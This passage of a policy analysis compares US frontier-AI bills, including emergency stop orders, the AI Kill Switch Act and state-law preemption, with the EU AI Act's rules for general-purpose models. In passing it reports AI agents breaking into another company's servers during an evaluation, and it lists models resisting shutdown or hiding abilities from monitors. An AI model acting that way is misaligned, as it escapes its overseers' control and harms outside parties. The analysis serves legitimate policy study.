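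The known facts probably would not have justified an order. The jailbreak would have had to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. If there were only a few minor flaws, as Anthropic described, they fall far short of that definition. Officials may have known of something worse, but Lutnick didn't describe it in his letter.

Anthropic's point about rival models would have helped it only partly. The definition covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", which favors a company whose competitors already sell the same ability. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information from a source "other than a foundation model". A secretary could therefore argue that a company can't defend a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

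### Would section 8 have blocked the export-control route?

Section 8 is written to be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law authorizes such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed section 8.

Whether this would have stopped the June letter depends on why Commerce acted. In the letter, Commerce gave a different reason, the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence users. A foreign spy agency could do a lot of harm with a good hacking model without killing anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. Commerce could therefore argue that its order did not concern catastrophic risk.

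Anthropic could have answered that the clause depends on an order's "purpose or effect" and applies even if catastrophic risk was only a substantial part of the reason. The reported fear was that Fable 5 would help people attack computer systems, and the bill lists help with a cyber weapon as a danger. But Anthropic would still have had to show that officials feared catastrophic damage, and a letter with almost no reasoning would have been poor evidence of that.

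On balance, the clause would have given Anthropic a reasonable case, but not a certain win. Oddly, officials have to follow section 8's procedure only if they claim a catastrophic danger. They can use any older law they find if they claim a smaller one. Congress could extend the clause to every security-related restriction, but that might also block ordinary export controls on shipping model weights to China. A narrower fix would be to bar Commerce from treating a customer's use of a model as an export unless Congress says otherwise.

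### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, who also signed the June 18 letter, wrote in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" in this episode and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

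The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. The secretary of homeland security would write the rules, and would have to consider whether to require milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to build any such controls, although an emergency order would be of little use against a model that its developer couldn't turn off.

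| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already occurred |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| Companies covered | Every frontier developer | At least $500 million in annual revenue from covered AI |
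| Time limit | 45 days, then terms of up to 90 days | None |
| Internal appeal | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within five days of a request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Court review | After a final order | Available immediately, for 60 days |
| Maximum daily penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

The main difference is that Homeland Security could act only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or behaving in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. It probably could not have used this power on Fable 5, where the concern was that people might misuse the model. Nor could it stop a model because tests showed that the model could guide someone through making a pathogen. But some of the incidents involve no injury, so the department could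 still act early if an operator lost control of a model.

The bill may also not cover the incident that Lieu used to argue for it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal their developer hadn't intended, which meets the bill's definition of a loss of control. But the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an evaluation. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but it would be better for Congress to specify this in the bill.

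The two bills could also conflict if both passed as written. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to section 8, so a developer could claim that a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophe was unenforceable. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), has no statutory text yet to compare with these two.

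### Political misuse or acting too late

A wrongful stop costs money, and a stop that comes too late can cost lives. Let C be the cost of taking a model offline, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability that the stop prevents it. Stopping the model is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose that stopping a popular model costs its developer and users $50 million a day, and that the attack officials fear would cost $1 trillion. A 45-day order would cost $2.25 billion, so it is justified if it has more than a 0.225 percent chance of preventing the attack. Adding a 90-day final order raises the total cost to $6.75 billion and the required probability to 0.675 percent. By the time they issue the final order, officials have also had several weeks to investigate. It therefore makes sense to require only a preliminary determination at first and a full finding later, as section 8 does.

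Officials can claim a probability of 0.25% for almost any very capable model. The president can fire the secretary of commerce, who would choose the hearing officer. An administration could therefore take a disfavored company's best model off the market for 45 days during a product launch or an election, then let the order lapse before a court could examine it. Congress would know within three days, but it couldn't lift the order without passing a law.

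Even an unused power gives officials leverage. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Trump's June order. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

Earlier court review would reduce the risk of the government misusing its power to stop models, with little loss of safety. A judge could examine a provisional order within 10 days, in secret if necessary, while it stayed in force. The government could still stop a model within hours, but it would soon have to show a judge its evidence. Unlike the other bill, the Kill Switch Act already lets a company go to court immediately, but it lacks the other bill's expiry date for orders.

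Neither bill does much about an official who refuses to act, since both provide only that the secretary "may" issue an order. Even when a licensed assessor refers an imminent danger to the secretary of commerce, the secretary only has to consider the referral, and no court or state could force him to go further. An administration that saw AI mainly as a race with China might decline to stop an American model even if the evidence would persuade most experts.

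### When the weights are already public

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the June letter would have had little effect on people who had already downloaded them.

Section 8 would have the same problem. The secretary could order a developer to stop distributing the weights and to take down its own copies. A website that knew about the order and kept hosting the files for the developer might count as acting together with the developer. But a stranger who had downloaded the model before the order would not have to delete it. The order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, but it would still bind only the same limited group of people.

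The Kill Switch Act might not reach these developers. It covers companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and a file that anyone can download and run at home is arguably none of these. Lieu's public case for urgency has been about closed models. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models".

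For an open model, an order therefore has to come before release. Section 8 allows that, since it covers development and internal use. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require a developer to announce a release in advance. The secretary might learn of the danger from an assessor or from a large developer's confidential reports on internal use. A developer in the lowest tier has neither an assessor nor that reporting duty, so the secretary could be unaware of a dangerous open model until its release.

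## How does the EU AI Act govern the same models, and where do American proposals differ?

The EU AI Act already binds companies that offer frontier models in Europe, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that break its model rules. The Act also bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring or border control, to manage its risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight.

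In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules for models stayed on schedule. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none in the main articles on general-purpose models, evaluations and fines.

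### Which models the Act covers

The model rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for foundation models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one, so the basic duties apply to many companies that no American frontier law covers.

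Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the abilities of the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Systemic risk under the EU AI Act is much broader than catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists disinformation at scale as an example of systemic risk, along with weapons development and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would not treat a model's ability to flood an election campaign with convincing false news as a catastrophic risk, because this would cause no injuries or property damage.

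Under *Article 51* of the Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the stricter category. Any model above the American threshold of 10^26 therefore faces the stricter duties if its developer offers it in Europe, unless the developer successfully contests the classification.

Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations or the company learns that it will. A company that approves a plan on March 1 to train a model past that threshold has to notify the Commission by March 15, perhaps months before the model is finished. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

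The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument has to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), so having few European customers probably wouldn't be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

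When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it considers factors such as how independently the model can act and which tools it can use, so a fairly small model that worked well as an autonomous agent could qualify. It also considers the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

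The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk worry that the compute threshold will soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 a year after the experts' statement.

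The EU's rules apply to models placed on the EU market, which leaves a gap for models that stay inside the company. According to the Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal work doesn't count as placed on the market if that work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. If an American developer kept its best model for its own research, the EU's rules might not cover that model, but the FRONTIER Act would.

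### What developers must do

*Article 53* sets four duties for all general-purpose models. The developer has to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request,
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits,
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

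Developers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and developers must report incidents "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

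#### Companies that modify a model

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that retrains someone else's model as the developer of a new one if the retraining uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 5 × 10^25. A start-up that retrains the model with only 10^24 operations therefore has no duties as a model developer.

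The FRONTIER Act counts the original training too, so it could treat the same start-up as a frontier developer even though the start-up did less than 1 percent of the training.

The European approach is fairer to small companies, but it can miss dangerous changes. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than training the model, so a company could do it while staying well below the one-third threshold. The code of practice partly addresses this gap. It calls for the original developer to build safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how it plans to release the model.

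### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for systemic risk are short and general, so the Code of Practice explains how a company can fulfill them. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from developers and civil society, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

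A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could, for example, submit its own risk procedures and explain why they meet each duty. It has more freedom than a signatory but less certainty that the Commission will be satisfied.

Article 53 allows companies that sign the Code to "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Only companies that follow formal European technical standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply. CSET somewhat overstates the benefit of signing by describing it as a presumption of conformity. Signing can still help a company facing a fine, because the Commission has to take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

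#### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Every signatory has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The FRONTIER Act covers all four named risks except harmful manipulation.

The company then writes a safety framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the tiers might be repeating textbook facts, helping a trained biologist, and guiding a beginner through the whole process. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. The framework must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

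A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company in the earlier example, which notified the Commission on March 15, would have until April 12. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They have to allow a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users may get around safeguards. If the risks are too high, signatories must add safeguards and reassess the model, and they may have to delay or withdraw it.

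The company decides what "acceptable" means, but it must defend that choice in a Model Report to the AI Office before release. The report must explain why the company chose to release the model and what would make its reasoning fail. For instance, a company might admit that its case depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its filter for questions about pathogens. The report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop or test other models, which would give officials some warning about AI systems building their successors.

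The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The public may learn little from it, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### Outside evaluators

Signatories generally have to let qualified outsiders test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable when the market for evaluators is small, but a company that offers them poor terms could use it as an excuse.

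After release, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can find out what a user could do after defeating the safeguards. Evaluators also see the model's written reasoning, where available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A company doesn't have to give this access for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one.

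The American proposals don't include these protections for researchers. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors deeper access to a company's records and staff, but the company would choose the assessors.

#### Incident deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a deadline that BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also notes;
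- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code's criteria for reporting an incident are unclear. The hardest question will probably be whether the model caused the harm. If a hospital's network fails after an attack that used several tools, including a chatbot, the chatbot's developer may need more than two days to find out whether it made any difference.

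### What the Commission can enforce

The systemic-risk duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it still intends to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

The European Commission can demand information and, under Article 92, access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This supervision is more direct than the FRONTIER Act's, which relies on private assessors.

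*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply. If the company offers during discussions to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. No provision in the FRONTIER Act clearly makes an assessor's recommendations binding.

The Commission could respond in two ways to the company in the earlier example, which never bought better security hardware. It could request a fix under Article 93, but only after carrying out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93's separate power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54, not Article 55, which contains the security duty. The Commission could also fine the company directly for breaking that duty. Either way, the company would have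 a strong financial reason to buy the hardware.

A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company, let it respond, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

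The Commission may struggle to use these powers well without more specialists. When the Code came out, the experts who had led its drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They described the staff as exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the leading laboratories by paying well above normal government salaries.

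### Europe and the United States compared

The table compares the EU's rules for models with systemic risk to the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary testing program in Trump's June 2026 order.

| | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California SB 53 | Federal executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Presumed above 10^25 operations; Commission can designate others | Above 10^26; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Above 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Cyber capabilities, as judged by the NSA's director |
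| Risk covered | Systemic risk, including harm to fundamental rights and society | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act | Cyberattacks |
| Who judges adequacy | The company, then the Commission | A licensed assessor, for very large developers only | The company | Government testers, but the company decides what to do |
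| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; Commission can test | Annual audit for large developers; assessment every six months for very large ones | None required | Voluntary government testing |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation | None for declining |
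| Power to stop a model | Commission can have it restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | Commerce secretary can halt development, release or internal use | None | None in the order; Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |

The EU covers more kinds of harm, but gives companies longer to report most incidents. If someone steals a company's model weights and nobody is hurt, California does not require a report. The FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours of the company discovering the theft, and the EU's Code of Practice within five days.

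If one person died because a chatbot gave bad medical advice, the Code would require the company to report it within ten days. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report, because one death is too few to count as a catastrophe and the company never lost control of its model.

The FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code also differ on what counts as adequate safeguards. The American bill lets a sufficiently valuable model pass despite a high risk, while the Code's rules for judging risk never mention benefits. A company might argue that benefits should count because the Code lets it use "other suitable metrics" to define its risk tiers. But if its model had a 5 percent chance of causing mass deaths, the company would have to explain to the AI Office why that risk was acceptable in itself, and it's hard to imagine a convincing explanation.

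The power to stop a model differs even more. The Commission can act on a wider range of dangers than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover, and without a fixed time limit. But Article 93 only lets it take a model off the European market. If a model seemed likely to escape during training in California, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce halt the training, while the Commission would have no clear way to do so.

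### A $20 billion company's fine

The maximum European fine grows with the company, and the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty grows with time. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

At $1 million a day, penalties for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would take 600 days to reach $600 million, and penalties for five simultaneous violations would take 120 days. Under California's law, the company would have to commit 600 separate violations to face the same total.

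| Worldwide turnover | Maximum EU fine | Days of one FRONTIER Act violation to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | 30 |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 600 |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 12,000 (about 33 years) |

The American penalty is therefore a serious threat to a young company but a minor cost for a conglomerate. The EU's €15 million alternative also falls hardest on small companies. It applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a company with turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of that amount.

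Actual fines would probably be much lower than these maximums. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so a company that filed its framework a month late would be unlikely to lose 3 percent of its turnover. The FRONTIER Act also sets only an upper limit, though for most violations it doesn't require proof of intent or negligence. If the $20 billion company defied an emergency order, its fines at $10 million a day would reach $600 million in 60 days.

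### Did American lawmakers copy Europe?

The EU AI Act and the American bills both start with a compute threshold and require a safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports. Opponents of the bills could fairly ask whether Congress is importing European regulation.

The FRONTIER Act's wording suggests that it draws on California's law rather than the EU AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same three exclusions as the California law (reproduced by Counsel Stack): publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The EU's definition of systemic risk has none of these exclusions.

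Biden's executive order used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, two months before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act was probably not copied from the EU AI Act, because it lacks some of the European law's more distinctive rules. It has no copyright policy, no summary of training data, no protection for fundamental rights and no duty to notify officials of a large training run. The EU AI Act also lacks licensed private assessors and a test that weighs benefits against catastrophe.

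AI companies developed the safety framework, the main feature the two systems share. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI published its own version that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The Code's risk tiers and the FRONTIER Act's risk thresholds turn the same idea into a legal requirement.

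This shared origin helps explain why both systems largely let companies choose their own danger levels and safeguards. Regulators would have some means of raising the standard, in the EU through the Code's requirement that companies keep up with the state of the art, and in the United States through the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

Europe may have more influence on how American law works in practice than on how Congress wrote it. The House bill requires a company to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The Code is an obvious candidate because most of the relevant companies have signed it. An American auditor might well start with the Code when deciding what counts as good practice, since it describes good practice in detail.

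### Does complying in Europe cover the American duties?

A company that follows the Code has already done much of the expensive work that the FRONTIER Act would require. It has identified the main dangers, tested its models, protected their weights and written procedures for handling incidents. It wouldn't need to repeat a biological-weapons test to give the result to a different government.

But it would still not meet several of the American bill's requirements. It would have to publish its framework and release reports, with redactions where necessary, instead of sending full versions mainly to the AI Office. It would have to report incidents faster and have a procedure for reporting a loss of control that harmed nobody. It would also have to register, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

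The Code doesn't replace the American audits either. A signatory must review its framework at least once a year and check whether it has followed the framework, but it can do this itself, while the FRONTIER Act requires an outsider. Europe's independent evaluators test the model, not the company's compliance or management, so a good result from them would satisfy neither the American audit nor the licensed assessment.

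Complying with the European rules therefore roughly covers most of the technical work that American duties involve, but not most of the legal obligations. It helps less for companies that haven't signed the Code. Meta would have to compare its own procedures with the American requirements one by one, and a company that doesn't offer its models in Europe might have no existing compliance work to build on.

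Congress could remove some of the duplication by accepting European documents where they meet the American standard. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no such arrangement. The simplest version would let a developer submit the relevant parts of its Model Report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy. Accepting European incident deadlines would be worse, because officials would wait five days instead of three to hear about stolen weights.

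## Should federal law replace state frontier laws?

From January 2027 a large developer of frontier models will have to follow laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal law with many of the same duties. Its sponsors' June 2026 draft would have overridden those state laws and others for three years. The July bill would instead limit states permanently but on fewer subjects, and Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand.

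### A 24-hour rule and a 72-hour rule

Suppose a state requires developers to report stolen model weights within 24 hours, while a federal law gives them 72. If a company discovers a theft at noon on Monday, its state report is due at noon on Tuesday and its federal report at noon on Thursday.

If the federal law expressly bars states from regulating incident reports, the state deadline is void. The company can wait until Thursday, even though it could have met both deadlines.

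If the federal law doesn't mention state law, a court may still find implied preemption. The company can obey both laws by reporting on Tuesday, so it can't claim that they contradict each other. It could argue that Congress chose 72 hours to give developers time to investigate, and that the state rule defeats this purpose. It could also argue that federal regulation of the subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Either argument might fail. The company would have a much easier case if federal law prohibited disclosure for the first 48 hours, because it couldn't obey both laws.

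Under floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum. The 24-hour rule stays in force because it is more protective, but the federal law would override a state rule that allowed 15 days. The company has to report by Tuesday, so the strictest state effectively sets the deadline for the whole country.

### Three versions of the clause

Under the June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The words "continue in effect" covered existing laws. "Development" meant what a developer does before release, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate what happened from release onward.

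Bullock points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to", which can displace a state law that merely refers to a subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. It held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. A state probably couldn't avoid preemption by rewriting a rule about training models as a rule about selling them.

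On that reading, the June draft would have displaced many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, and part of another California law on watermarks. Bullock says it would also preempt a Texas law that prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He thinks it might preempt some states' child-safety rules for chatbots too, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

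California could have argued that some of the duties it imposes, such as reporting an incident with a model already on the market, concern events after release. Lawsuits over that distinction might have taken up much of the three years.

Section 9 of the July House bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. AB 2013 would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, because they cover reports by employees, not disclosures by the company. This would benefit employees, since the bill has no whistleblower section of its own.

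The three areas don't clearly include a ban on releasing dangerous models. California might therefore lose the power to make a developer publish its safety framework but keep the power to revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and a court would have to decide whether the scheme impliedly preempts it. It would be odd if the sponsors had meant to take away only the milder power.

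The limit on state incident-reporting rules may be broader than the sponsors intended. It covers safety and security incidents "involving an AI model", and section 9's definition of a developer has no compute threshold. A state might be unable to require incident reports from the maker of a small biology model such as ESM3, even though the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require them. A court could narrow the clause because its heading refers to "Frontier AI", but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the clause to frontier developers. The problem is smaller in the other two areas because they depend on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only for frontier models.

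Trahan's revision turns section 9 into a floor, meaning that states could set stricter rules. She hasn't released the full text, so the last column of the table is the least certain.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, section 9 | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it displaces | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | "New substantive obligations" in three areas | Laws less protective than the federal one |
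| How long | Three years | Permanently | Not yet public |
| California SB 53 | Largely displaced | Framework, release-report and incident duties displaced if "new" covers existing laws; whistleblower section probably stays | 15-day incident deadline gives way; whistleblower section probably stays |
| New York RAISE | Largely displaced | Same duties at risk, and probably registration | Depends on how courts compare it with federal law |
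| Illinois SB 315 | Largely displaced | Same duties at risk, and also audits; whistleblower section probably stays | Whistleblower section probably stays; audits closely match the federal ones |
| California AB 2013 | Displaced | Probably stays | Probably stays |

### What does "new" mean?

The bill doesn't define "new", which could mean at least two things. If it means new in time, states couldn't add obligations after the Act passed, but SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would stay in force. If it means additional to federal law, a state could enforce a duty that matched the federal one but nothing stricter, regardless of when the state passed its law.

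The sponsors evidently wanted to displace the existing state laws. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the clause is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes", and the summary names all three. But a summary isn't part of the statute, and a judge who sticks closely to the text may give it little weight. A state could also point out that the July bill dropped the words "continue in effect". The bill bars states from "enforcing" such obligations as well as adopting them, but the ban on enforcement might apply only to later laws.

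Even the first reading leaves hard cases. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a company could argue that the audit was a new obligation because nobody had been required to perform one yet. Illinois would reply that the law had already passed. If New York's Department of Financial Services wrote rules in 2028 under a 2026 statute, the state would find it harder to argue that those rules weren't new.

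If federal law displaces the existing state laws, California's framework requirement could lapse up to a year before the federal one begins. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. Congress could avoid all these disputes by naming the state laws it wants to displace and keeping each one in force until its federal replacement starts.

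### Who decides whether a state law is more protective?

A federal floor avoids the argument about "new" but requires someone to compare laws that differ in several ways at once. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both give developers 72 hours to report most incidents. But RAISE requires a report on stolen model weights only if someone is hurt, so its incident rule is weaker despite the same deadline.

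Penalties are also hard to rank, because the order depends on how long a violation lasts. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a second violation, while the federal maximum is $1 million per day. For a second violation, the federal maximum is therefore higher only if the violation lasts more than three days.

The result also depends on whether the comparison covers whole laws or single provisions. If a court decided that SB 53 was weaker overall, California might lose its whistleblower protections along with its 15-day deadline. Comparing single provisions would keep the whistleblower protections, but companies would have to work out which parts of each state law still applied.

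If the final text doesn't assign the decision, courts will make it one lawsuit at a time, and courts in different regions may disagree. The new Under Secretary could decide faster and more consistently, but she would work for an administration that has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws, so states would hardly trust her to be neutral. Federal medical privacy rules offer a partial solution. They preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and define that term, which gives judges a more specific test than a general idea of protection.

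### Attempts to displace state law without Congress

In December 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14365 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband money that they could otherwise spend on things besides building networks.

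Neither measure cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A state can refuse the broadband money and keep its law. It can also challenge the condition in court, because agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach conditions to federal funds. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", Broadband Breakfast reported.

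The administration has also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Fiefia's frontier bill, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so opposing the White House evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

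In a legislative framework published on March 20, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those protecting children and consumers, as well as their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. The framework would therefore have removed state frontier laws without creating a comparable federal system, whereas the FRONTIER Act offers a replacement.

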